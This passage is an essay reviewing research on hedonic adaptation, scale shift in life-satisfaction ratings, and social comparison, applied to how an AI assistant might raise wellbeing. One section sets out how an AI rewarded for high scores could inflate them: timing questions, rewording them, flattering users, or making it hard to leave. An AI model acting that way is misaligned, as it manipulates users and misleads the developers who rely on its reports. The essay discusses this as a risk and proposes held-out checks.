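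The results for divorce and widowhood conflict with Lucas's earlier findings of lasting effects from both in the same panel. Part of the disagreement may be statistical. Fewer people remain in the data many years after an event, so the later estimates are imprecise, and failing to reject complete adaptation does not show that it happened. The results for layoffs and unemployment are easier to reconcile. A layoff is a single event, and many people soon find other work, while an unemployed man still faces the same problem every day.

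The curves may also reflect changes in the marriage itself. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* points out that marriage may be more fun in the first few years, before couples run out of things to say to each other. In the background model, satisfaction would then fall because *x* had fallen, not because *r* had caught up. An assistant could address that, for instance by helping a couple find time for each other. A rise in income doesn't have this ambiguity, because an extra €5,000 a year is worth as much ten years later if it keeps up with prices.

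Comparing people with their own past can also mislead, because satisfaction may change with age regardless of what happens to them. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas, who matched people who married with similar people who stayed single. The married people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction, but the single people's satisfaction declined over the same years, so the married people were permanently more satisfied than the single people.

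Marriage made no lasting difference to people's happiness when compared with their own earlier level, but it did when compared with similar people who didn't marry. The second comparison is the right one for judging an AI, which should make people better off than they would have been without it. The matching isn't perfect, though, because people who marry may differ from those who don't in ways the survey didn't record.

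Some bad events look milder when the people who experience them are compared with matched controls. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* (2022) tracked life satisfaction, belonging, self-esteem, meaning and gratitude for a year around traumatic events, job losses and births. All five stayed roughly stable. A year is too short to show much about the lasting effects of unemployment, though, and many of the people who lost jobs had probably already found new ones.

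Annual interviews give a fairly imprecise picture of how people adapt. One widow may answer the survey a month after her husband's death and another eleven months after, and a researcher who knows only the year will treat them alike. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) dated events to within three months instead of twelve, which gave a clearer view of adaptation, especially to bad events.

### Feeling and satisfaction after an event

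Most panel studies measure satisfaction, so they provide less evidence about a hedonic target than people often assume. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 313 samples and 65,911 people. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on satisfaction than on feeling. After the birth of a child, satisfaction and feeling moved in different directions. Whether people generally regard an event as good or bad explained little about its effects.

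In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), the economist Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each part of the previous day. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, and they felt worse than employed people doing the same things. But they spent no time at work and more time on things people enjoy, and over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good.

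An assistant that targeted how users feel from moment to moment might therefore treat a user's long unemployment as a minor problem, while one that targeted life satisfaction would treat it as an urgent one. More data on adaptation won't settle which target is right.

People's emotions also seem to settle quickly after relationship changes. Dolan (2022), in *Major romantic relationship events affect our psychological well-being much less*, reports on research that tracked people's emotions before and after moving in together, marriage, separation and divorce, and found only temporary changes.

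Two revised theories show the same split between mood and satisfaction. The psychologist Robert Cummins compares mood with body temperature. In his theory, automatic processes keep each person's mood within a range, perhaps between 70 and 80 on a 100-point scale. Ordinary troubles push it towards the edge of the range, and only severe ones push it out. Bruce Headey once defended a set-point theory but came to think that lasting change is common. Luhmann and Intelisano suggest that the two are explaining different things, because Cummins writes mainly about mood and Headey's data are about satisfaction.

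### How many people change for good

Headey and Ruud Muffels sorted people in the German panel by how their satisfaction changed over 25 years. Lysberg, Bertelsen and colleagues (2020) report in *Change and stability* that 61 per cent of them were stable, 24 per cent had changed for the long term, and the rest fluctuated. Lysberg and colleagues also studied 14,531 Norwegians who had answered three surveys over about 20 years, starting when they were between 20 and 39. Only about 20 per cent were stable, between 6 and 9 per cent had changed for the long term, and more than 70 per cent fluctuated.

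Most of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. The Norwegian study counted only shifts of at least two standard deviations as long-term change. On a similarly strict definition, 9 per cent of people in the German panel had changed. Three answers in 20 years are also too few to tell a real fluctuation from a bad week. Large and lasting changes seem to happen to about one person in ten, and smaller ones to perhaps one in four.

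Correlations over time also suggest that happiness is less stable than personality. As the gap between measurements grows, the correlation between people's answers about their happiness falls until it levels off at about 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for personality. Luhmann and Intelisano cite an estimate that stable influences account for 52 per cent of the differences in life satisfaction, 42 per cent of those in feeling and 83 per cent of those in personality.

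Even this stability doesn't prove that people have a set point. A woman who keeps the same husband, job and house for 20 years may report the same happiness throughout because her life hasn't changed. Her answers would be just as stable if she had never adapted to anything.

Life satisfaction is also more stable among people who are more satisfied. Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction*, followed 12,643 Australians through at least eight annual surveys. Among those whose average was 6.5 or higher, a typical person's answers had a standard deviation of 0.87 points from year to year. The figure was 1.54 among those who averaged between 4.5 and 6.4, and 1.96 among the few who averaged less than that. So the set-point idea fits contented people best. The people an AI would most want to help have the least stable satisfaction, but it moves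 both up and down, so they are not necessarily easy to help.

Headey later argued that lasting change in happiness comes partly from people's choices about their partner, how they balance work and leisure, how much they exercise, and whether they take part in social life and volunteering. An assistant could help with these choices. But people who volunteer or exercise more may have become happier for some other reason first, and a panel study can only partly rule that out.

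### Money, tested by lottery

Of all life changes, researchers have come closest to an experiment with gains in money. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. It compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so the differences in their winnings were due to luck alone. The researchers also registered their analysis in advance, which stopped them from searching the data for a striking result.

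People who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade, with no evidence that the effect faded, as it should have under the treadmill theory. But the effect was small, about 0.037 standard deviations for each $100,000. If a standard deviation is 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, $100,000 raises satisfaction by 0.07 points, or about one and a half WELLBYs over 20 years. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, even $1 million would raise satisfaction by only 0.37 standard deviations. The 1978 study included only 22 winners, so it would probably have missed an effect this small.

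Winning had significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health than on overall satisfaction. This gives some support to the old view that money does more for how people judge their lives than for how they feel, a view that the comparisons of richer and poorer people had weakened. The increase was especially large for satisfaction with finances, which seems to explain much of the rise in winners' overall satisfaction.

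Lottery studies provide the best causal evidence on wealth and adaptation, but their findings may not apply to pay rises. A lottery prize is a lump sum that doesn't reflect the winner's ability or standing at work, whereas a pay rise is tied to a job, and colleagues may get one too.

### Studies since 2024

Groß, Haffa and Möhring (2026), in *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, analysed data on 98,224 people from Australian and German panel surveys. Events that people partly bring about, such as divorce and job loss, predicted later falls in life satisfaction in both countries, while events outside their control, such as bereavement, had no consistent effect after two years.

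This broadly agrees with the older findings, but the grouping is crude. The effects of divorce and unemployment seem to fade at different speeds, so an average of the two doesn't describe either accurately. Groß and colleagues also found that people with lower satisfaction were more likely to later go through a divorce, job loss or similar event, so some of the unhappiness after such events was probably there before them.

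The researchers had expected exercise to cushion people against bad events. Over two years, physically active people did lose less satisfaction after events of the first kind. After bereavement and similar events, however, only active people's satisfaction fell in the following year. An assistant that prescribed exercise as a general protection against misfortune would go beyond this evidence.

*Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* (Greyling and Rossouw, 2024) measured mood from the wording of tweets in ten countries. Mood fell when governments imposed COVID-19 lockdowns and again when Russia invaded Ukraine. It returned to its earlier level in the second week after lockdowns began and the third week after the invasion. Taken at face value, this is the fastest adaptation in any of these studies. But the people worst affected may have been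 tweeting less, or about other things. Also, none of the ten countries was fighting in the war.

### Why some changes fade and others don't

One plausible explanation is attention. Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a circumstance affects people for as long as it keeps drawing their attention. People soon stop noticing a new car, but chronic pain interrupts them all day. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert added that people stop thinking about events once they have made sense of them. On this view, the woman's pain should fade slowly, and her injured hand should bother her mostly when she tries to do something that needs two hands. Diener and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had yet tested these ideas rigorously.

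Variety also seems to slow adaptation. In a model by Sonja Lyubomirsky and Kennon Sheldon, someone who spends a raise entirely on restaurant dinners soon takes good food for granted and gets annoyed by ordinary food. Her expectations rise more slowly if she spends the raise on many different things or keeps appreciating what she has. A short study that followed people over time gave the model some initial support. An assistant that manages a budget could apply this quite easily by spreading the money over concerts, train tickets and a better mattress.

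### Where an AI's help would last

The table summarizes the evidence by event. The effects are averages, mostly from Germany, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and mostly on life satisfaction. They are changes in people's answers, which may differ from changes in how people feel.

| Event | How far and how fast people adapt | How sure this is | Where an AI's help would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Up 0.23 points around the wedding, then back to baseline within about two years, though perhaps above similar people who stay single | Fairly sure of the average return, unsure of the comparison with single people | Mostly for people who were dissatisfied before, and for couples who keep the marriage enjoyable |
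| Birth of a child | Back to baseline within a few years, with feeling and satisfaction moving differently | Moderately sure | No good reason to expect a lasting change in either direction |
| Divorce | Satisfaction recovers over several years, but perhaps not completely | Disputed, even within the same German data | Mostly in the worst years, with lasting benefit uncertain |
| Death of a spouse | Most of the loss fades over about eight years | Fairly sure that people recover, less sure that they recover fully | Support through a long recovery, which adds up to a lot even though the loss fades |
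| Unemployment | Satisfaction recovers little, especially in men, and stays lower even after a new job; feeling over the day may hardly change | Fairly sure for satisfaction, unsure for feeling | Keeping people in work, or getting them back to it quickly |
| Moderate disability | About half of the loss fades | Unsure, since the main estimate comes from one country | Preventing it, and perhaps restoring lost abilities, though these studies did not test that |
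| Severe disability | Between almost none and about 30 per cent of the loss fades | Fairly sure that a large loss remains | Preventing it, where the stakes for one person are highest |
| Large lottery prize | No sign of fading after 5 to 22 years, but only about 0.037 standard deviations for each $100,000 | Sure for Swedish lottery players, less sure for pay rises | Getting people more money helps for a long time, but only a little unless the sum is very large |

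## Is the return a change in feeling or in how people answer?

When newlyweds' reported satisfaction falls back to its old level, researchers see only that people are choosing the same numbers as before. The newlyweds may have got used to being married, or they may still be happier than they were but now expect more from a life they would rate an eight. If the second explanation, called scale shift, is right, an AI could do people lasting good that never appears in their answers.

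### A gain that leaves the score at six

Suppose we could measure a nurse's happiness on a fixed scale, and it rises from 5 to 7 when she moves to a better job. When a survey asks her to rate her life from 0 to 10, she takes 0 to mean the worst life she can imagine having and 10 the best. Before the move, those two lives are at −1 and 9 on the fixed scale. Her happiness of 5 is six points above the worst life, so she answers 6. The new job then changes her idea of what is possible, and the two lives move up to 1 and 11. Her happiness of 7 is also six points above the worst life, so she answers 6 again.

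In the background model, the reference point *r* can produce this flat score in two ways:

adaptation: happiness = *b* + (*x* − *r*), and score = happiness

scale shift: happiness = *b* + *x*, and score = happiness − *r*

The score is *b* + *x* − *r* whether the return is a change in feeling or in how people answer, so a series of scores of any length can't separate the two. Prati and Senik (2026) draw the same distinction in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* and conclude that no study has yet definitively separated them.

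Asking the nurse to rate her old life again seems to help, but the answer fits both accounts.

| | Happiness before and after | Score before and after | Her old life, as she rates it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has adapted | 5, then 5 again | 6, then 6 | 4, because she judges her old job by her new standards |
| Her scale has shifted | 5, then 7 | 6, then 6 | 4, because she remembers how she felt but grades it more strictly |

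People can also change how they use a scale when they rate bodily feelings. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example of a person who rates their chronic pain 7 out of 10, has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same pain 5.

Some changes in how people judge their lives are not measurement errors. The person who takes up Scrabble when she can no longer play tennis may really be happier. Health researchers call both this and the kidney stone case "response shift", but only the kidney stone case is a scale shift.

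### Tests on patients

Chronically ill people tend to rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. To test whether patients simply rate everything more generously, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life with 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down. Each group of patients rated its own illness higher than healthy people did and also ranked it higher among the 25, but the groups' average ratings across all the items were about the same. More generous rating would have raised patients' scores for every condition without changing the order.

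Healthy people rated life with the lung disease at 54 out of 100. Patients who said their own illness was similar to the one described rated their lives at 72. So lenient rating probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the study compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone from health into illness. A patient might also rate her own life more leniently than she rates a list of conditions.

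People seem to adjust the scale when they rate themselves. Peter Ubel and colleagues found that older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the question gave no age, they apparently compared themselves with people their own age.

*Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that interviewed patients, also found signs of scale shift in ten of them. Some patients compared themselves with sicker people, and some lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. But lower expectations can change how a person feels as well as how she answers, and the interviews can't show how much each changed.

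### Comparing memories with old answers

Panel surveys sometimes ask people how satisfied they were a year or more ago, so researchers can compare the remembered score with the one they gave at the time. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik did this for more than 60,000 adults in four countries. On average, people understated their past happiness and overstated how much their lives had improved. Unhappy people overstated both their past happiness and how much their lives had got worse.

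The 2022 study treated these gaps as memory errors. In 2026 Prati and Senik treated them mostly as scale shift, after subtracting an estimate of the memory error. To get that estimate, they asked about 1,600 Americans to recall ratings they had given two weeks earlier, since their scales had probably not shifted in that time. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points too low on average. Prati and Senik assume that this average error is no larger after one year or five. As a check, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their past income, and found the same average error after one year as after two. This gives the assumption some support, but people can remember a salary as a figure, which they can't do with a mood.

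With this correction, several odd results disappear. Ukrainians rated their lives about the same on average in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the corrected ratings fell by about two points. Germans reported unusually high satisfaction in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but in 2022 they remembered 2020 as worse than the years before it. War and lockdown more plausibly lowered people's standards for a good life than left people as happy as before. The Ukrainian survey may also have missed many of those worst affected, such as people who had fled the country.

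The corrected scores also track people's lives more closely. In a British panel, events such as getting a new job or paying off a debt explained about 3 per cent of the yearly changes in raw satisfaction and 10 or 11 per cent of those in corrected satisfaction. In German data from the 1980s, the birth of a child lowered raw scores but not corrected ones.

This could still be an effect of memory, because the correction relies on how people compare their present with their past. A man who has just been promoted may assume his life has improved and so remember last year as worse than it was. His answers would then fit the events in his life very well even if he felt no different.

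Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, used British panel data to ask which events change how people use the satisfaction scale. Events that lowered satisfaction usually also lowered the standards people rated it by, especially unemployment and widowhood. If so, raw scores understate the harm, and part of the recovery that widows report may come from lower standards rather than greater satisfaction. However, most of the effects Kaiser studied stayed about the same size after correcting for these changes.

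People also notice that their standards change. When Prati and Senik asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years, 42 per cent said it was higher and 20 per cent lower. Only 30 per cent thought neither end of their scale had moved.

The wellbeing researcher Mark Fabian calls this "scale norming", and argued in 2022 that it undermines the use of life satisfaction data for judging welfare. People can do it on purpose, for example by reminding themselves to be grateful that they aren't ill. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews to study how people choose a score. They question the standard assumptions that the steps on the scale are equal, that different people use the scale in the same way, and that each person uses it in the same way over time.

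### Tests that don't rely on memory

In a vignette test, everyone rates the life of the same imaginary person, and researchers treat differences in the ratings as differences in how people use the scale. In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) notes that such studies usually find modest effects. The test works only if people rate an imaginary life the same way they rate their own, and Ubel's findings on older adults suggest that people may not.

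Calibration questions, such as how bright a light is, have the same right answer for everyone. If one person rates a light at 7 and another rates the same light at 5, researchers can use the difference to adjust their other answers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried this with about 3,350 online workers and found substantial differences in how people used scales, which were related to age and other characteristics. An assistant could ask its user the same calibration questions every few months to see whether her answers drift. But this could miss a change in her idea of a good life, because she might still rate lights the same way.

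Harrison tests for a stretched scale, on which each step covers more happiness than it used to. If losing a job always lowers real happiness by one point, and each step becomes 1.54 times as wide, the reported loss shrinks to 0.65. In German data from 1991 to 2022, with about 650,000 observations, the average effect of five events, including bereavement, separation and unemployment, fell by about 35 per cent. Harrison allowed for age and for how common each event was. But the effect may also have fallen because the events became easier to bear, for instance because fewer people now look down on a couple who separate. The test also can't detect a scale that moves up without stretching, because the scores before and after the event would fall by the same amount.

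### Can anyone average the answers?

In 2019, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made the more radical objection that the numbers people give only rank their answers from worse to better. Suppose two people both rate their lives at 6, and after a year with an AI assistant one answers 4 and the other 9, so the average rises to 6.5. If we relabel the 9 as a 7 because the top steps of the scale are narrow, the order stays the same, but the average falls from 6 to 5.5 instead of rising.

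Averages can mislead even when one group looks better at every level. Suppose 30 per cent of people in one town are very happy, 50 per cent are pretty happy and 20 per cent are not too happy. In another town the shares are 25, 50 and 25. If the three answers are worth 10, 5 and 0, the first town averages 5.5 and the second averages 5. But "very happy" covers everyone from the cheerful to the ecstatic. If the very happy people in the second town are ecstatic and worth 20 each, its average rises to 7.5, above the first town's. Bond and Lang argue that without extra assumptions about how happiness is distributed, researchers can essentially never use answers like these to rank two groups by average happiness.

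Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied in 2022 with data showing that the lower people rated their job, relationship or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later. The likelihood rose in close to a straight line as ratings fell. We would expect this if the steps on the scale were roughly equal, provided the urge to leave rises in proportion to unhappiness. But it doesn't show that people use the scale the same way over time, because if everyone graded more strictly each decade, the least satisfied would still be the most likely to leave.

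The philosopher Michael Plant argued in 2020 that we should expect people to treat the steps on a survey scale as equal. People want their answers to be understood, so they read the scale the way they think others will, and equal steps are the obvious choice. An older experiment that Prati and Senik describe fits this. People asked to match ages to labels running from "young" to "old" divided the human lifespan into five equal intervals of 15 years. But the intervals would presumably be longer if people lived to 120, so Plant's argument is stronger for equal steps than for ends that never move.

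I think these replies answer Bond and Lang well enough for most practical purposes, because reversing a ranking often takes a very odd scale. But Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found a problem with the size of effects when they recalculated results from more than 80 economics papers. Slightly unequal steps rarely changed whether something raised or lowered satisfaction, but they made estimates of how much one thing matters relative to another unreliable. An assistant needs those estimates to choose between pain relief and a pay rise.

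### What an AI would do with the scores

An AI that trusts raw scores may reject the improvements that help most. Suppose the nurse's new job makes her 2 points happier for ten years, a total of 20. If her scale shifts so that the gain she reports halves each year, her answers will show gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to only about 4. A weekly dinner with friends that made her 0.5 points happier over the same ten years, without shifting her scale, would show a total of 5. The AI would then choose the dinners, even though the job does her four times as much good. If half of the fading were real adaptation and half scale shift, the job's benefit would add up to 12, still more than twice that of the dinners.

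An AI rewarded for high scores could also raise them without improving anyone's life. It could ask for a rating just after good news, or after mentioning someone worse off. Job-seekers, for example, rate a salary as more satisfactory when they compare it with lower ones. It could change the question from "the best possible life" to "the best life for someone in your situation", or be so friendly that users feel rude giving it a low score. All of this could happen without the AI intending it, because training would favour whatever timing and wording raised scores.

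In *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) asked people how accurately they report their own happiness. Respondents admitted to substantial misreporting, which varied with the experience they were reporting on. Those who expected to exaggerate did report being happier.

The training that teaches the woman to expect less would raise her score even if it only lowered how good she has to feel to answer "eight" and didn't make her feel any better.

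Asking people directly how their lives have changed would avoid some of these problems. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, found that life events explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation in people's answers to this question as in the difference between two ratings. The answers also depended less on the mood of the day. In British data, 37 per cent of people who gave the same rating two years in a row said they felt better or worse than the year before. However, an AI could also cheat on this question by persuading people that their lives used to be worse than they were.

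### Signals other than the score

Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating. An assistant could notice whether its user sleeps better, sees friends more often or stops looking for another job. Prati and Senik found that their corrected scores predicted marriages and births better than raw scores did, which suggests that people's behaviour holds information about their happiness that their ratings don't. But behaviour also depends on the options people have. A woman who can't pay rent on her own may stay with a husband who makes her miserable, and an AI could keep its users by making it hard to leave.

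Scale shift should affect sampled mood less, because people don't have to compare their whole lives with the best they can imagine. It still has some effect, as the kidney stone example shows. An AI could also inflate the mood scores by learning when its user is usually cheerful and sending its questions then.

Researchers can measure heart rate, stress hormones and brain activity without asking people to rate their feelings. But a racing heart may mean fear or delight, and researchers usually interpret such signals by comparing them with what people say they feel. Some brain circuits respond less to repeated rewards. This shows that part of the body adapts, but it doesn't show that a person's happiness returns to its earlier level.

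Friends and relatives can notice changes that a person misses or hides, but they also use rating scales in their own way. In *Visual analogue scales*, people with dementia rated themselves at 73 out of 100 on average, and those rating on their behalf gave them 67. On another version of the scale, the figures were 60 and 39. Both groups showed signs of scale shift. Lacey's healthy volunteers also thought life with lung disease was much worse than the patients did, so an AI that relied on outsiders could devote a lot of resources to relieving misery that people don't feel.

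Because these signals fail in different ways, developers could reward an AI on some and hold others out of training as a check. If a user's ratings rose for a year while her sleep, her friendships and her husband's description of her stayed the same, developers would have good reason to suspect that only her answers had changed.

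## Do gains cancel out when other people gain too?

If a woman judges her pay against her colleagues' pay and they all get the same rise, her satisfaction can stay the same even if she never gets used to the money and never changes how she answers surveys. This kind of comparison is a particular problem for AI, because an assistant that works well for one user may soon have millions of users, including the people the first user compares herself with.

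### Putting other people in the model

So far the reference point *r* has followed only the person's own circumstances. Now let part of it follow other people's. Let *a* be the level she has personally got used to, and *o* the average circumstances of the people she compares herself with. If others get a weight of 0.6, then

*r* = 0.4*a* + 0.6*o*

happiness = *b* + (*x* − *r*) = *b* + 0.4(*x* − *a*) + 0.6(*x* − *o*)

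In each period, *a* closes half of its gap with *x*, as *r* did before. The table gives her happiness above baseline if everyone starts at the same level.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only she gains 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6 |
| Everyone gains 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Everyone else gains 10 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

If she alone gains 10, the gain is worth 10 to her at first. If everyone gains 10, it is worth only 4 to her, because the others' circumstances rise along with hers. Adaptation then wears away the 4 in both cases, but if she alone gained, she keeps the other 6 for as long as she stays ahead. If everyone gains except her, she loses 6, and nothing in the formula restores it.

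Adaptation therefore shrinks a gain over time, whoever else gains, while comparison makes a shared gain smaller from the start. The two are easier to confuse outside the model. If she spends her pay rise on a house in a richer street, *o* gradually increases as she gets to know the neighbours, and her happiness falls just as it would if she were getting used to the money.

The formula also implies that shared losses hurt less than private ones. Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, found something similar when they simulated people with different set points and speeds of adaptation. Comparison softened income shocks that hit many people, but made the lasting changes in well-being larger when only a few were hit. People with low incomes and high set points were the most likely to get stuck at a lower level of well-being. A simulation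 only shows what its assumptions imply, and the weight of 0.6 used here is also invented, so we need evidence to tell how much weight people really put on others.

### The Easterlin paradox

A large weight would help explain a puzzle that Easterlin described in 1974. Richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but Americans on average had not become clearly happier as their country grew richer. In the modern version, as stated in *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), richer countries are happier than poorer ones at any one time, but happiness doesn't rise noticeably faster in countries whose economies grow faster over decades. "Happiness" here means how people judge their lives, usually their life satisfaction.

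*Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2008) is the best-known challenge to the idea that gains cancel out. Stevenson and Wolfers reasoned that if people cared mostly about how their income compared with their compatriots', a given difference in income should go with a much larger difference in happiness within a country than between countries. They found that the two differences in happiness were about the same. They also found that happiness rose with economic growth in Japan and much of Europe, but they were less sure by how much.

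The United States was an exception, which Stevenson and Wolfers attribute partly to inequality. Output per head grew by 93 per cent between 1972 and 2006, but most of the gains in household income went to people near the top. In the survey that asked Americans about their happiness, the rise in family incomes was equivalent to every family becoming only about 19 per cent richer. Even if money matters as much as Stevenson and Wolfers think, that would raise average happiness too little for anyone to notice.

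They also worked out how much room their data leave for comparison. One formula that fits is

happiness = 0.36 × log(own income) + 0.09 × log(own income ÷ average income)

Doubling one person's income raises both terms, while doubling everyone's raises only the term for own income, which preserves four fifths of the benefit. This corresponds to a weight of 0.2 on others in the background model, though the data also fit a weight of zero. With a weight of 0.2, a shared gain of 10 would start out worth 8 instead of 4.

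O'Connor replies that such studies often reflect the business cycle. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series can make it look as if growth raises happiness when happiness is only returning to its earlier level. He wants series of at least ten years, preferably longer. He and Easterlin also set aside 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began after the collapse, since these mostly recorded a recovery. Their research covers up to 123 countries. O'Connor says that even on their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth a year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point.

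A century of such growth makes a country 2.7 times as rich as it would have been. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used a worldwide poll from 2009 to 2019 and found that a person who is 2.7 times as rich as another is only 0.4 points happier on a scale from 0 to 10, other things equal. So O'Connor's largest estimate is bigger than the undisputed effect of income among individuals. Evidence for the paradox has to come from the other estimates, which are smaller or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

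Oparina and colleagues partly agree with each side. They find that growth raises happiness in low-income countries, but that income has no significant effect of its own in rich countries once they control for factors such as health and social support. However, rich countries spend some of their income on better health, so controlling for health may hide some of the benefit of growth. In their summary for the Economics Observatory, *Does getting richer make people happier?*, they accept that ten years is a short time for judging long-run trends and that cause and effect are hard to separate.

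O'Connor disputes the result for poor countries too. Nigeria's output per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but Nigerians became less satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction in India stagnated despite similarly fast growth. These cases are striking, but a few countries can't settle the question, because much else changes over 20 years.

Even if O'Connor is entirely right, that would not show that comparison cancels the gains. He lists several other explanations, including adaptation, pollution, congestion and weaker social ties. In China, rising unemployment and cuts to welfare seem to have offset the benefits of growth. He also cites research in which growth was more likely to go with rising happiness where inequality was stable or falling and people's trust in each other did not decline. To find out how much comparison matters, researchers need to see how a person is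 affected when someone else's income changes, or when she learns what others earn.

### Neighbours and colleagues

In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) combined average local earnings with a survey that followed 8,944 Americans in couples for about six years. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more were less happy. An increase in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal cut in a person's own income, and the link was stronger for people who saw more of their neighbours. Taken literally, this suggests a weight close to 1, far above the 0.2 that fits Stevenson and Wolfers's data.

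But besides raising the standard of comparison, richer neighbours pay for better parks and schools and push up rents. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) uses American data and finds that people do better when their immediate neighbours are richer, but worse when their wider region is. A tenant who can no longer afford her flat because her city has grown richer has suffered a real loss, whether or not she envies anyone.

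Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, avoided this problem by changing what people knew without changing their pay. In 2008 a newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online. The researchers emailed randomly selected staff at three University of California campuses about the website, then surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from about 19 per cent to almost 50 per cent, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

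Among the 6,411 people in the analysis, those paid below the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their pay and work, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People paid above the median became no more satisfied. Fewer than a third of those who got the email visited the site because of it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

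If people had only wanted clues about their own prospects, learning that colleagues earn more should have cheered them up, because they might earn as much one day. So Card and colleagues have good evidence that people compare their pay with others', but less evidence that they envy them, because one question in the satisfaction index asked whether pay was fair. A lecturer who finds out that she earns less than a colleague doing the same work may be angry at the university without wishing him any harm. Also, only about one in five employees answered the survey, and it asked about their jobs rather than their lives.

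A similar test took place across Norway in 2001, when tax records became easy to search online and anyone could look up a neighbour's income. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to estimate that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. The change was larger among people with better internet access, as we would expect if the online records caused it. Putting the records online didn't change anyone's income, so adaptation to money can't explain the result.

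However, people don't always seem to mind when others do well. Card and colleagues mention a study by Peter Kuhn and others of a Dutch lottery that gives prizes to a randomly chosen postcode. Living near winners did not make people less happy, but people who lived next door to winners and had not entered the lottery later spent more on cars. Comparison can apparently change what people buy without measurably changing how happy they are.

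### Would people choose to be relatively rich?

In the 1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, staff and faculty at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 and other people would earn $25,000; in the second, they would earn $100,000 and other people would earn $200,000. About half chose the first, where they would earn less but still more than other people.

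The half who chose to be ahead could still have cared more about their own incomes than about other people's. Suppose a person's happiness rises by one point with each doubling of their own income and falls by *w* points with each doubling of everyone else's. Choosing to be ahead halves their own income, which lowers their happiness by one point. It also halves other people's incomes three times, from $200,000 to $25,000, which raises their happiness by 3*w* points. They should therefore choose to be ahead if *w* is more than a third. Some may also have thought that being relatively rich would get them a better house or more influence, even with prices fixed.

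Economists call something a positional good if its value depends on having more of it than others have. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents were most positional about attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about holidays. Most would rather have four weeks off while others had eight than two weeks while others had one. An assistant that took this seriously would spend less effort on its users' rank and more on their free time. For the woman with four options, pain relief is probably the least positional, since a neighbour who is also free of pain takes nothing away from her. Her pay rise may be worth much less if the whole office gets one. (People may also start to compare their friends with AI companions that never get tired of listening.)

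### Giving people money

In a trial between 2011 and 2013, the charity GiveDirectly gave randomly chosen poor households in rural Kenya cash worth $709 on average at local prices. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro found that recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.17 standard deviations. With James Reisinger, they also found that people became less satisfied with their lives when others in their village got richer, and that this loss outweighed the direct benefit of the money. The loss was greatest among those who had received nothing, but it faded with time. They found no clear harm on other measures, such as stress and depression.

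Haushofer and four other economists later studied transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 households across 653 Kenyan villages, with more encouraging results. Recipients spent much of the money locally, so people who had received nothing also earned and spent more, and their psychological wellbeing showed no sign of falling. How the charity chose recipients may explain part of the difference. In the earlier trial, some poor families got money while equally poor families next door got none, whereas in the later one every eligible family in a chosen village got it, so the neighbors left out were mostly better off to begin with. If this explanation is right, an AI that distributes benefits should avoid giving them to only some members of a group who see themselves as equals.

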